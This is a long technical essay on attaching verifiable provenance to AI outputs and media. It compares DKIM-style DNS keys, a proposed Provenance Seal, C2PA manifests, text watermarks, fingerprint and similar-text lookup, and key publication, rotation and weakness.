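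Recording the envelope creates a privacy problem that DKIM didn't have. If a message listed all its delivery addresses, each recipient could see who had received a blind copy. The draft therefore forbids listing a bcc address in any copy sent to someone who is not a bcc recipient. The sender has to prepare separate copies, but this is a small amount of extra work to keep the addresses private.

### Context for an AI output

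The context of an AI answer affects how people understand it. The two most detailed designs that put keys or key hashes in DNS are Flores's draft and *Sign your outputs*, the March 2026 blog post. Both give the provider a set list of fields to sign. Flores makes every field mandatory and fixes their order, which is sensible because many DKIM signers left fields unsigned when coverage was optional.

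Each field prevents a different misunderstanding:

| Field | *Sign your outputs* | Flores | A possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | In the certificate and DNS name | Yes | Holding the wrong company responsible |
| Model name | Yes | Yes | Taking a small, cheap model's answer for that of the company's best model |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Taking an old answer about the law for a current one |
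| Hash of the prompt | Yes | Yes | Taking words that the user asked for as the model's answer to a neutral question |
| Recipient | No, only a request number | No, only a random number from the user's software | Taking advice about somebody else's case as advice about one's own |

The provider's name is the easiest field to leave out, because a key published under the provider's domain already identifies the provider. The model name and the time are useful, but the signature shows only that the provider stated them.

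The prompt is the most important field to sign along with the answer, because an accurately quoted answer can still mislead people. Suppose a student preparing for a debate asks a chatbot for the most persuasive speech against vaccination. Somebody posts the speech online with the provider's signature and presents it as the model's answer to "Are vaccines safe?" The provider did serve those words, so if the signature covers only the answer, it is valid and a reader can't discover the trick by checking it.

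If the signature also covers a hash of the prompt, a reader can ask for the prompt and check it against the hash. If someone posts a speech the AI wrote and presents it as the answer to a question about vaccine safety, that question will not match the hash. An honest person can use the hash to prove the context of a quotation. But the signature is valid even if the prompt is never shown, so the person who posted the speech can refuse to reveal it.

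What counts as the prompt also matters. In Flores's draft, the hash covers the body of the request exactly as the provider received it. Chat software often sends the earlier conversation with each new question, and then the hash covers that too, which is useful because an instruction from ten messages ago can shape the latest answer. But the hash leaves out anything the provider adds later, such as its own standing instructions to the model. If the user goes through another company's app that adds its own instructions, the user may not have the text that the provider hashed, and without it can't prove what the prompt was. *Sign your outputs* includes a hash of the input but doesn't define what the input contains.

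Neither design names the recipient. The closest equivalent is Flores's exchange identifier, which is useful only to the software that chose it. If a request has no identifier, the provider leaves the field empty, and the seal is not tied to any exchange. Somebody could therefore take a signed answer about one patient's symptoms and show it to another patient as advice about their own.

DKIM2's solution would not work well for AI outputs. A mail server knows where it is delivering a message and can compare that address with the signed one, but a person who reads a chatbot's answer in a report has nothing to compare. People also often want a signature so that they can share the output. *Sign your outputs* suggests that researchers could attach signed answers to their papers and that insurers could accept signed risk analyses. A check that failed for everyone except the original user would prevent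 both.

### The privacy cost of signing more

Anyone who receives the signed record can read its fields. A user's name would connect that person to the text for as long as copies existed. A request number reveals less, although the provider could probably use its logs to match it to an account. The text lengths in the *Sign your outputs* record also show whether the user typed one line or pasted a long document.

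A hash of the prompt is more private, but short prompts can still be guessed, and knowing the length makes that easier. Flores's random identifier doesn't prevent guessing because it is sent outside the part of the request that the provider hashes. In practice, a request that contains a whole conversation and settings is much harder to guess than a single question.

The hash also makes a leak more damaging. If a user publishes a signed answer but keeps the conversation private, somebody may later leak it. The user could otherwise claim that the leaked conversation was forged, but the hash lets anyone who has the exact request show that it matches the signed answer.

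Both designs use a single hash for the whole input, so a user who chooses to disclose part of it can't prove that part while keeping the rest secret. Someone who pasted in their medical history before asking about an insurance contract would have to reveal the history to prove what they asked.

Providers may prefer to sign less because a fully signed answer would be easy to pass on and reuse, and they would be paid for it only once. *Sign your outputs* predicts that they will compromise on signatures that expire, or that cover the model but not the full input. Leaving out the prompt would also protect users' privacy, but readers couldn't check the context of the vaccination speech.

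The hash of the prompt seems worth including, but the recipient's name does not. The hash addresses the most serious way of misleading people with a genuine answer, and in most cases the user can still decide whether to reveal the prompt. The recipient's name would identify the user every time they shared an answer and would prevent few misunderstandings. When a prompt is short and sensitive, such as a question about a named person's health, the user can still share the answer without its signature.

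## Tying a signature to text or media that has no fixed header

To check a signature, the recipient needs both the signature and content that still matches it. Email makes this fairly easy, because the header carries the signature and the body usually arrives much as the sending server hashed it. An image file can carry a signature in its metadata. A paragraph copied from a chatbot has neither a header nor a place for metadata.

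The Provenance Seal proposed by Flores is a detached signature, meaning it is sent separately from the content it covers. The user's software receives it in a header field of the web response or, for a streamed answer, in an event near the end of the stream. Copying the answer into a report does not copy the seal. Even if the user also saves the seal, the bytes of the copied answer may differ from those the provider signed.

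### Canonicalization in DKIM

Mail servers sometimes rewrap a long header line or replace a tab with a space. Readers wouldn't notice such changes, and canonicalization is meant to keep them from breaking the signature. Crocker and colleagues define two sets of rules, "simple" and "relaxed", and the signer chooses one for the header and one for the body.

Under the "simple" rules, the header must arrive exactly as it was sent, and the body may change only in the number of empty lines at its end. These rules apply to both the header and the body unless the signer chooses otherwise.

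Under the "relaxed" rules, the software puts the names of header fields into lower case, joins wrapped lines, reduces every run of spaces and tabs to one space, and deletes spaces around the colon and at the end of the field. A subject line would change like this:

```
As sent:          SUBJect :  Is  dinner   ready?
After "relaxed":  subject:Is dinner ready?
```

In the body, the "relaxed" rules also reduce each run of spaces and tabs to one space, and ignore spaces at the ends of lines and empty lines at the end of the message. They don't change words, punctuation or capitalization, so changing "dinner" to "Dinner" in the body still breaks the signature.

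Crocker and colleagues justify these rules by what a DKIM signature is for. Most signers want to show that their domain took responsibility for a message, and an extra space makes no difference to that. But spaces do sometimes carry meaning. Consider this short program in Python:

```
for order in orders:
    if order.paid:
        ship(order)
        count += 1
```

Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong together, so this program counts only the paid orders. If the last line is moved four spaces to the left, the program counts every order. The "relaxed" rules reduce both indentations to a single space, so the two programs have the same body hash, and a DKIM signature on one is valid for the other. This seldom matters in email, and a signer worried about it can choose "simple" for the body. It would matter more for chatbots, which write a lot of code.

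### Exact bytes in the Provenance Seal

Flores forbids any canonicalization of the content, so a verifier must not change spaces, line endings or character encoding before checking the seal.

The only preliminary step is to undo any compression, because machines between the provider and the user may recompress a response differently, and the user's software often sees only the decompressed version. Decompression always restores the same bytes, so it cannot cause disagreement.

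Flores is strict about this because two programs may apply a rule differently. The draft keeps the seal in the header, although an answer that arrives in one piece is normally in JSON, a text format for structured data that could conveniently hold the seal too. If the seal were in the JSON, the verifier would have to remove it and reconstruct the rest, and two programs could disagree about a space or a comma.

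For the same reason, the seal on such an answer covers the whole JSON response and not just the words in it. A response can also contain the model's reasoning or its calls to other software, and Flores doesn't want each verifier to decide which parts count as the answer. But a reader who has only the words can't check the seal, even if every character is right. A streamed answer is easier to check because its seal covers the pieces of content joined together, which may be just the text.

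### One changed space

Suppose a provider streams and signs this answer:

> The boiling point of water at sea level is 100 °C.

The sentence has 50 characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, each of them takes up one byte except the degree sign, which takes up two, so the provider signs 51 bytes. The user pastes the sentence into a word processor, which replaces the space between "100" and "°C" with a non-breaking space to keep the number and the unit on the same line. The sentence looks the same and still has 50 characters, but a non-breaking space takes up two bytes, so there are now 52. Written in hexadecimal, the bytes for "100 °C" are:

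```
With an ordinary space:      31 30 30 20    C2 B0 43
With a non-breaking space:   31 30 30 C2 A0 C2 B0 43
```

The hash is different, and the signature fails. DKIM's "relaxed" rules wouldn't help, because they apply only to ordinary spaces and tabs.

A designer could add a rule for non-breaking spaces, but copying causes many other small changes. Word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. Chatbots often mark bold words with asterisks, which the app converts to bold type, so a copy of the displayed text has no asterisks. Every verifier would have to apply every rule in the same way, and each rule would let another kind of change go undetected.

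Partial quotation is even harder to handle. Suppose the signed answer is "This medicine is safe for most adults. Do not take it during pregnancy." If someone quotes only the first sentence, the signature fails even though every quoted word came from the provider. The failure is useful here because the quotation omits a warning, but the signature would also fail if the quotation omitted only a harmless line such as "I hope this helps!"

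DKIM's body-length limit is no help here, because the signer has to choose the cut-off point in advance, without knowing what somebody will quote.

A reader who doubts a quotation can instead ask for the complete answer and its seal, verify the seal, and look for the quoted words in the answer. This works well if someone has kept the original bytes. A person who expects a dispute, such as a customer relying on a signed risk analysis, has a reason to keep them, but most people who copy a paragraph from a chatbot have no such reason.

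### Manifests inside media files

An image, audio or video file can carry its own signature. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026) puts a signed manifest inside the file. In the simplest case, the manifest's hard binding is a hash of the file's bytes.

The hash can't cover the manifest itself. The manifest contains the hash, so adding it to the file would change the value that it records. The signer therefore records which bytes to leave out. In one of C2PA's examples, the excluded range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long, so the hash covers the rest of the file:

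```
hash = H(bytes 0 to 9,959, then bytes 14,173 to the end)
```

The signer writes this hash into one of the manifest's statements, which C2PA calls assertions. A separate part of the manifest, the claim, lists a hash of each assertion, and the signature covers the claim. If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they also update that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they update the claim, the signature fails. DKIM's body hash works much the same way, with one fewer step.

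Many formats divide a file into labelled parts, or boxes. For JPEG and PNG images, C2PA recommends hashing by box, which is more flexible than counting bytes from the start of the file. For MP4 video, it also allows a Merkle tree, in which the signer hashes each piece separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until few enough are left to store. A viewer can then check one piece of a long video without downloading all of it.

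C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* explains why the signer lists which parts to leave out of the hash instead of which to include. If the signer listed the included parts, an attacker could add material that changed what people saw or heard without changing the hash. DKIM2 takes the same approach to header fields.

A hash can cover information that the signer doesn't vouch for. Cameras often record the location of a photo, and C2PA recommends that the hard binding cover this metadata to protect it from changes. But the signer vouches for the location only if it repeats the location in an assertion. A news agency can therefore protect a photographer's GPS data without claiming to have checked it.

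A hard binding is meant to match one exact file, so a smaller or recompressed version doesn't match, even if it looks identical. A screenshot is a new file without the manifest, and many social media platforms remove metadata from uploaded files. Like a Provenance Seal, a manifest is most useful to someone who has the original file.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media: Why the C2PA Specifications Fall Short* (2026) warns that C2PA could mislead people who rely on it too early, and advises against using it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

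### C2PA's three methods for text

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification defines three ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher, a company that describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification, publishes software for all three. Another developer, WritersLogic, publishes a separate package for each and explains in more detail what the hashes cover.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | What the hash covers |
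|---|---|---|
| HTML | In a script element at the top of a web page, or at another address that the page links to | The whole page, except the script element if there is one |
| Comment block | In a comment in a program or other structured file, or at an address given in the comment | The file's exact bytes, probably without the comment block |
| Invisible characters | After the last visible character of the text | The visible text, after a small amount of canonicalization |

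According to WritersLogic's *c2pa-html*, a web page's hash covers the link to the manifest, so an attacker can't point the page to a different manifest without breaking the binding. The hash covers the page exactly as stored, so the check fails if a publishing system changes even the style of the quotation marks in the page's code. WritersLogic advises publishers to add the manifest after the last step that changes the code, or to keep it outside the page.

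The comment block suits program code and settings files, in which a computer ignores comments. WritersLogic's *c2pa-structured-text* gives an example for Python, where comments start with a hash sign. With the address shortened, it looks like this:

```
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://example.com/abc.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
print('hello')
```

Since this method uses exact bytes, it would detect the change to the order-counting program that DKIM's "relaxed" rules miss.

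The two developers seem to disagree about whether the hash covers the comment block. Encypher's software reports which bytes to leave out, but according to WritersLogic's HTML documentation, the comment method has nothing to exclude. Encypher must be right at least when the comment contains the whole manifest, because a hash can't cover a record that contains the hash. If the comment contains only an address, the hash could cover it or leave it out. Flores hoped to avoid this kind of disagreement by forbidding canonicalization.

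Neither of these methods helps when somebody copies a paragraph from a web page, because the manifest belongs to the page and is not copied with the text.

### Invisible characters

The remaining method is meant for text that people copy and paste. It uses variation selectors, which are 256 invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems. A byte can have 256 values, so software can write each byte of a manifest as one variation selector. The software adds these characters to the end of the text, after another invisible character and a short label, also invisible, that identifies them as a C2PA manifest.

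The manifest is three to four times as large in this form, because each of its bytes becomes a selector that takes three or four bytes in UTF-8. A 4,213-byte manifest, the size in C2PA's image example, would add at most about 17,000 bytes to the 51-byte sentence about boiling water.

To check the text, the verifier extracts the manifest, removes the invisible characters and converts the rest to Unicode's Normalization Form C (NFC) before hashing it. Some characters have more than one encoding. For example, the "é" in "café" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, which makes the word five or six bytes long. NFC converts both versions to the five-byte one. WritersLogic's *c2pa_unstructured_text* explains that text from a clipboard may arrive in either form.

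NFC corrects only a few of the changes that copying can cause. It leaves a non-breaking space as it is, so the changed sentence about boiling water fails here too. But unlike DKIM's "relaxed" rules, it preserves a program's indentation.

The method also works only if the reader copies the whole answer. If someone copies only the first sentence of a signed answer, they lose the manifest at the end and the quotation looks unsigned. If they copy only the last sentence along with the invisible characters, the software finds a manifest but the hash doesn't match, so the signature appears broken. Both can happen even when the quotation is accurate.

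Some programs may also drop or alter invisible characters. WritersLogic's software has an optional checksum, which is not part of C2PA's standard, so it can detect a damaged manifest before trying to read it. According to WritersLogic, the specification recommends using invisible characters only when no other method is feasible.

### The objection from Unicode

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the invisible method breaks the rules of the Unicode Standard. They wrote the paper in January for the Unicode Technical Committee, which maintains the standard, as background for a discussion, not as a formal proposal.

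According to the Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23*, variation selectors let a text specify a standardized variant of a character. For example, a selector after a heart symbol can ask for the coloured emoji instead of the plain black version. C2PA instead uses long runs of selectors to store data. Constable and Hadley accept that the characters are valid but argue that this use violates requirements in section 23.4 of the Unicode Standard.

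They also acknowledge two weaknesses in their case. First, Section 23.4 doesn't explicitly mention conformance, so a reader has to combine it with a definition elsewhere in the standard to see that its requirements are binding. Second, the committee complained that some earlier proposals for invisible markers would interfere with searching and text display, but C2PA is unlikely to do so because it puts the data in one place.

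Constable and Hadley suggest that the scheme may have seemed urgent because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Unicode specialists might assume that for text this means structured formats such as PDF and HTML, but regulators might expect a mark even in a plain text file. They report that Microsoft, at least, would argue for leaving plain text out of the requirement.

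The Unicode Consortium's minutes record a long committee discussion that covered fragility, security and conformance, and included the observation that text with embedded metadata is really structured data. The committee asked for clearer wording on improper uses of variation selectors and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. A Unicode Consortium document then proposed precise definitions for version 18.0 of the Unicode Standard, including one for invisible characters in the wrong place.

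C2PA does not seem to have answered the objection publicly, and version 2.4 still includes the method. The objection matters because the method works only if other companies' software preserves the characters. If Unicode clearly classifies them as misplaced, developers will have a good reason to delete them or make them visible.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A soft binding is meant to survive changes that break a hard one. It can be a watermark, a hidden pattern that the signer adds to the content, or a fingerprint, a short value that software calculates from the content. Similar images have similar fingerprints, unlike their cryptographic hashes, so someone has to choose how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. The software will miss resized copies if this limit is too strict and match different pictures if it is too loose.

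C2PA uses soft bindings mainly to find lost manifests. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and puts an identifier in the image as a watermark. If the image later loses its manifest, software reads the identifier and fetches the copy. The manifest can also contain a fingerprint, which the software compares with the image to check whether someone moved the watermark from another picture.

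If there is no watermark, the software can search the repository by fingerprint. C2PA recommends that the user then look at the result, because a near match may be wrong. In its example, Charlie sees a news photo on social media and wants to know where it came from. The platform has resized the photo, and the copy has no manifest. Charlie's browser calculates a fingerprint and sends it to a service run by news organisations, which finds the published photo and its manifest. Charlie compares the two pictures before relying on the information.

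In this example, the signature applies only to the published photo. A fingerprint and Charlie's visual comparison link the copy on social media to that photo. C2PA therefore does not allow a soft binding to replace a hard one.

A soft binding can also expose a false manifest. In another of C2PA's examples, Mallory takes Alice's old video of civil unrest, replaces her manifest with his own and presents the video as recent. His hard binding is valid because he signed the file himself, just as an attacker can re-sign an altered email under example.org. A journalist who searches by soft binding finds Alice's manifest, sees that it is older and decides not to trust Mallory's. This works only if Alice stored her manifest in a repository that the journalist can search.

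### Watermarks in text

A text watermark usually affects the model's choice of words, because text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens are often about equally suitable, so the provider can use a key to influence which one the model chooses. Somebody with the key can detect the pattern over a long passage, but not from a single choice. Because the watermark is in the words, it survives copying and the replacement of one kind of space with another.

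A watermark needs a passage in which the model had real choices. *A Unique Unicode Approach to Large Language Model Output Encoding* (ilpfoundry) quotes a 2024 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which warns that watermarks are unreliable when there are few plausible answers, with completing "1 + 1 =" as an extreme example. The sentence about boiling water is almost as bad, since most people who knew the answer would write something similar.

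If detecting a watermark requires the provider's secret key, outsiders can't check for it. The provider could publish the key, but then others could use it to add the watermark to their own text. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze et al., 2023) addresses this problem with a scheme in which the provider adds the watermark with a private key and anyone can check it with the public key, as in DKIM.

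The watermark is an actual digital signature, spread over the text. In outline, the model first writes a short opening passage as usual. The provider hashes this passage and signs the hash, which gives a string of bits. The model then writes the rest in blocks of several tokens, and each block carries one bit of the signature:

```
Opening passage:   m
Signature:         Sign(private key, H(m)) = s₁ s₂ s₃ ... sₙ
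Block i:           write a block Bᵢ and keep it if h(Bᵢ) = sᵢ;
                   otherwise write it again
```

Here h is a hash function that outputs a single bit. About half of possible blocks give the right bit, so the model needs two attempts on average. To check the text, the verifier hashes each block, reassembles the signature and tests it against the opening passage with the public key.

This method is unsuitable for short answers. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, so at one bit per eight-token block, it would need 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text. A shorter signature would need fewer tokens, but the sentence about boiling water would still be too short to hold one.

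Fairoze and colleagues also assume that the model has enough choice in how to write each block. If only one continuation makes sense, writing the block again won't change its bit. To handle predictable stretches, they use error correction, adding redundant bits so that the verifier can recover the signature when some bits are wrong. Detection also requires a long enough stretch of the text to stay intact, so the method tolerates cutting better than rewording. Researchers are still working on public-key watermarking, and a newer scheme, DHMark, appeared in August 2026.

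A public-key watermark of this kind covers less than a DKIM signature does. Its signature covers only the opening passage, and the rest of the text mostly serves to carry that signature. A valid result is good evidence that the provider's model produced part of a document, but somebody else may have written other parts.

### Looking up similar text

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has proposed "fuzzy provenance" for AI-generated text, which means searching the texts a model has generated for a similar passage. The copy doesn't have to carry any extra data, and small changes to spaces or punctuation need not prevent a match.

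The difficulty is in deciding what counts as similar. One simple measure takes all the three-word sequences in two texts and calculates what share of them occur in both. The original sentence about boiling water compares with two altered versions as follows:

| Altered version | Sequences in both | Different sequences in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100 °C. | 5 | 13 | 38% |
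| The boiling point of water at sea level is 90 °C. | 7 | 11 | 64% |

The sentence with the wrong temperature scores much higher than the one that only reorders the words. Measures that compare meaning would probably match the reordered sentence, but they may still treat 90 and 100 as nearly the same. Because a percentage alone could make a false quotation look authentic, a lookup should show readers the original passage so that they can see what changed.

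A match also doesn't show that the text came from the model. Many textbooks contain the sentence about boiling water, and a chatbot has almost certainly written it too. A teacher who looked it up could wrongly conclude that a student had used AI. The risk is much smaller for a distinctive 500-word passage, since two writers are unlikely to produce the same one independently. Even then, the model may have repeated text a person wrote first.

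If the provider keeps the records and runs the search, it has to store the answers it gives users, or something derived from them. The reader has to send the provider the passage and trust its reply. A signature on the stored original would let the reader check that the provider had served it, but the reader would still have to judge whether the passage was copied from that original.

### How the methods compare

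| Method | Does it survive copying? | Risk of naming the wrong source | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest in a media file | Only in an exact copy of the file | Low, if the reader checks who signed it | Anyone with C2PA software |
| C2PA manifest in HTML or a comment block | Only in an exact copy of the page or file | Low, with the same condition | Anyone with C2PA software |
| C2PA manifest in invisible characters | Yes, if the copy is complete and the software preserves the characters | Low, with the same condition | Anyone with C2PA software |
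| Watermark with a secret key | Often, if the passage is long enough | Moderate, as the result is a matter of probability | The provider, or someone it gives access to |
| Watermark with a public key | Sometimes, if a long enough stretch remains unchanged | Low for the marked passage, higher for the whole document | Anyone with the public key |
| Fingerprint search for images and video | Usually, even after resizing | Moderate, so a person should compare the results | Anyone with access to the repository |
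| Search for similar text | Usually, even after small edits | High for short or common sentences, much lower for long and distinctive ones | Whoever has access to the records |

Methods that survive more changes to the content are generally more likely to identify the wrong source. Public-key watermarks are a partial exception, but they need long texts.

Only some of these methods would work with keys in DNS. A provider could publish the key for a seal or a public-key watermark there, and anyone could check either one without asking the provider. The searches need a service that someone must keep running, perhaps for decades.

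For images and video, C2PA's combination of a soft binding and a signature seems most sensible. The soft binding finds the original record, the signature shows who made it, and a person compares the copy with the original. The same approach could work for long passages of text, but a provider would have to store many private conversations in case someone later wanted to check one. For a single sentence like the one about boiling water, none of these methods can reliably show that a retyped copy came from a chatbot.

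## Publishing, replacing and withdrawing keys

A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose key made it. In DKIM, whoever controls example.net can publish a key under that name without anyone's approval, whereas a C2PA signer needs a certificate from an authority in C2PA's trust list.

### A domain or a certificate

A DKIM key costs almost nothing for a company that already has a domain. An administrator generates a key pair and adds a record to DNS. Some technology companies already publish keys in a format much like DKIM's. *I scanned 39 AI companies' DNS records* found them at Microsoft, Hugging Face and Perplexity, among others. These keys appear to identify servers that AI models connect to, not to sign what the models write.

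Fraudsters can use such an open system too. Somebody can register examp1e.net, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and sign mail that passes every check. A large mail service can then check the domain's reputation, but a person who finds an unfamiliar domain name attached to a picture has no such record to consult.

C2PA's authorities check more. According to DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*, the company validates the applicant's organisation and confirms that the product is on C2PA's list of conforming products before it issues a certificate. To get a product on that list, its maker has to go through a conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the programme examines the product's security, including how it generates and stores keys, and gives it one of two assurance levels. Readers can therefore learn something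 about the signing software from a certificate, as well as the signer's name. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's policy can join the list of authorities.

These checks take time and money. SSL.com, which sells certificates, acknowledges in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that stricter requirements raise costs and may shut some signers out. *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* describes the company's partial solution, a free one-year certificate with 2,500 time stamps. That is about seven a day, enough for a small newsroom but not for a popular image generator. Applicants must also first pass the conformance programme. Someone who runs an open model at home with their own software probably won't do that, but could publish a key under their own domain today.

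Paquin's *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal* would bring domain control into C2PA. A creator would make their own certificate and publish it at a fixed address on their website. Software would then show that the identity statement in a manifest came from that site. It is meant for people such as independent artists and athletes, who often have a website but no accredited organisation behind them.

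Paquin concludes that an intruder who seized the website could block checks by removing the certificate but could not sign as the real owner. This seems too optimistic, because the intruder could add their own certificate, and software that followed the proposal would accept it. DKIM has the same weakness, because anyone who takes over a domain can publish new keys under it.

A large AI company could afford either system. Domain control works well when readers already know the company's domain; otherwise, a trust list is more useful.

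### C2PA's change of lists

A trust list can also change after someone has signed. C2PA's first trust list, the interim list, determined which certificates its Verify website treated as known. C2PA has since introduced an official list with a public policy for certificate authorities. It stopped adding certificates to the interim list on 1 January 2026, but those already on it work until they expire.

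C2PA promises that content signed under the interim list, while the certificate was valid, will always count as valid under the older rules. But the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* requires checking software to distinguish this content from content signed under the official list. According to SSL.com, the software no longer has to accept the interim list. One program may therefore show a photo from 2025 as coming from a known signer while another does not, although the photo and its signature are unchanged. Even Verify kept using the interim list for a while after the freeze.

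### What DNSSEC adds

Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so an attacker on the network between the verifier and the domain's DNS server may be able to substitute a different key.

With DNSSEC, the owner of example.net signs the domain's records. The operator of .net publishes and signs a hash of example.net's DNSSEC key, and the operators of the DNS root do the same for .net. A verifier that has the root's public key can check each step down to the record it needs. This chain of authorities is much like a chain of certificates, but the domain's owner already depends on the organisations in it.

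The scheme in *Sign your outputs* assumes DNSSEC. Without it, an attacker could supply a false key and then a false answer that matches it.

The Flores register limits the damage from DNS attacks because its keys are not in DNS. Flores concludes that an attacker who interferes with DNS alone can make genuine answers look unattributed or cause false alarms, but can't forge a seal. The attacker can also suppress the DNS record, leaving the verifier with only the registrar's signature. Flores therefore recommends that software remember the hashes it has seen and treat a missing one as suspicious.

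DKIM has worked without DNSSEC partly because mail services usually look up keys through DNS servers that they run or choose carefully. Someone checking a quotation in a café may be using whatever DNS server the café's network provides. DNSSEC would help in that case, but not if someone broke into the account that controls the domain, because DNSSEC would then sign the intruder's records too.

### How domains have kept their keys

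Under DKIM, each domain manages its own keys, and many have done it badly. Wang and colleagues used DNS lookup records from two Chinese security companies to find which DKIM keys 3.6 million domains had published between June 2015 and November 2020, and how long each key stayed published.

| Finding | Share of domains |
|---|---|
| Had a key that was at least one year old | 21.9% |
| Had a key that was at least five years old | 8.6% |
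| Used the same key as another domain | 66.9% |
| Had a key of 1,024 bits or fewer | 84% |
| Had a key of 512 bits or fewer | 0.2% |

The ages are minimums. The data cover less than five and a half years, so a key could reach five years only if somebody looked it up in the first few months. The most popular domains were more likely than average to have old keys. Of the 54 domains in the data that were among the world's 100 most popular, 68.5% had a key at least five years old.

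A domain may no longer sign with an old key that is still in DNS. Administrators often leave the old key in place when they add a new one, because they forget it or don't know when it is safe to remove. eBay had at least 20 selectors, and the keys under 13 of them had not changed in five years. A thief who obtained any of the matching private keys could sign mail as eBay.

Forgotten keys can cause trouble even if nobody steals them. The mail service Zoho used to sign with a body-length limit. It dropped the limit and switched to a new key, but left the old key in DNS. Old messages signed with the limit therefore still passed verification, and an attacker could have added text to one and sent it again. Zoho removed the key after the researchers reported it.

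Most key sharing came from mail services that sign for their customers. One Google key served 289,120 domains, so anybody who stole it could have forged mail from all of them. Giving each customer a separate key would reduce this risk less than one might expect, because the service would probably keep all the private keys in the same place. It would help more against an attacker who works out private keys from public ones, because that attacker would have to break each key separately.

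Surveys like this are rare because DNS has no command that lists a domain's selectors. According to secvuln.info, a researcher usually needs mail from a domain to find its key. A newer collection comes from ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024). Its developers gathered selectors from volunteers' mailboxes and public lists, tried them on a million popular domains, and found about a million keys.

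They used this collection to look for keys made with poor random numbers. If two RSA keys happen to share a secret prime, anyone can find it by calculating the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two public numbers:

```
n₁ = p × q₁
n₂ = p × q₂
gcd(n₁, n₂) = p
```

Dividing each number by p then gives its other prime, which breaks both keys. The developers recovered no private keys this way, but they found some public keys with small factors they could not explain. This result is fairly reassuring about how domains generate keys, but the test does not detect keys that are too short.

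### Short keys

In 2012 Google was signing its mail with a 512-bit RSA key. The security researcher Zachary Harris showed that anyone could break such a key within hours on rented computers, and he used this weakness to forge emails from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin (Matthew Green, *Ok Google*, 2020). Google and other companies then moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits.

Other domains were slower. NIST had recommended against 1,024-bit keys from the end of 2013, and in 2018 the IETF told DKIM signers that they should use at least 2,048 bits. Yet the weakest key was exactly 1,024 bits at 82.9% of the domains that Wang and colleagues studied. Longer keys look more common if one counts keys instead of domains. In another large collection of DNS data, 2,048-bit keys overtook 1,024-bit keys in 2021 and outnumbered them about two to one.

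Researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number in February 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that an 896-bit number was factored.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much harder a 1,024-bit key would be to break. For the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number n grows approximately as

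```
exp( 1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3) )
```

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this estimate, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Regular replacement gives a 1,024-bit key some protection, because the domain may have withdrawn it before an attacker finishes. A key that stays in DNS for five years gives the attacker plenty of time.

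The DKIM2 draft by Clayton and colleagues still allows 1,024-bit keys, though it recommends at least 2,048 bits. It also uses the same DNS records as DKIM, so a domain could adopt DKIM2 and keep an old, weak key.

The draft adds ML-DSA-44, a signature algorithm that should resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and Ed25519. Every DKIM2 verifier must support the new algorithm, but signers may choose another. The main drawback is that an ML-DSA-44 signature takes up 3,228 characters, compared with 88 for Ed25519. That length is manageable in an email header but would be awkward at the end of a short chatbot answer.

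Email can wait longer for this change than AI outputs can. An email signature only has to resist forgery until the receiving server checks it. If someone may want to check a picture in 2045, its signature has to withstand the computers of 2045, or other evidence has to show that the signature existed before anyone could forge it.

### Checking a signature years later

A mail server usually checks a signature soon after the message is sent, and the key has little use after that. Google introduced a selector called "20161025" to replace "20120113", and Wang and colleagues found that lookups of the old one almost stopped in January 2017. A domain can delete an old key after a short transition period.

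If an AI provider removed its old keys from DNS, nobody could use DNS to check the outputs signed with them. *Sign your outputs* therefore proposes keeping old keys at dated names, such as `model-4.2026q1.models.example.com`. This works while the provider exists, keeps its domain and leaves the record unchanged. But a customer who wanted to use a signed answer against the provider would depend on the provider to keep publishing the key.

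Outsiders can keep copies of the keys instead, as ZK Email does. Its developers can also recover some keys that nobody saved. For an RSA signature σ on a padded hash m, σᵉ leaves the remainder m when divided by n, so σᵉ − m is a multiple of n. Two messages signed with the same key give two such multiples:

```
σ₁ᵉ − m₁ = k₁ × n
σ₂ᵉ − m₂ = k₂ × n
```

Their greatest common divisor is n, apart from any small factors that k₁ and k₂ share, and e is nearly always 65,537. Two old emails are therefore enough to recover a lost public key. But the calculation shows only that one key signed both emails. A forger could invent a key and sign two messages with it, so there must be other evidence that at least one of the emails is genuine.

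Saved keys are also open to doubt, because a DNS record has no signature without DNSSEC, and a reader has to trust that the archive copied it correctly. ZK Email time-stamps its entries, which shows that it did not invent a key recently, but not that the key ever belonged to the domain. Saving the DNSSEC signatures as well would give better evidence for domains that use DNSSEC, but ZK Email had not yet started to do this in 2024.

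C2PA deals with old content by using time stamps. When a product signs a manifest, it can send a hash of the data to a time-stamping authority, which C2PA approves through a separate trust list. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. Suppose the time stamp is T, the signer's certificate is valid from A to B, and the certificate authority later revokes it with effect from R. The signature's timing is acceptable if

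```
A ≤ T ≤ B   and   T < R
```

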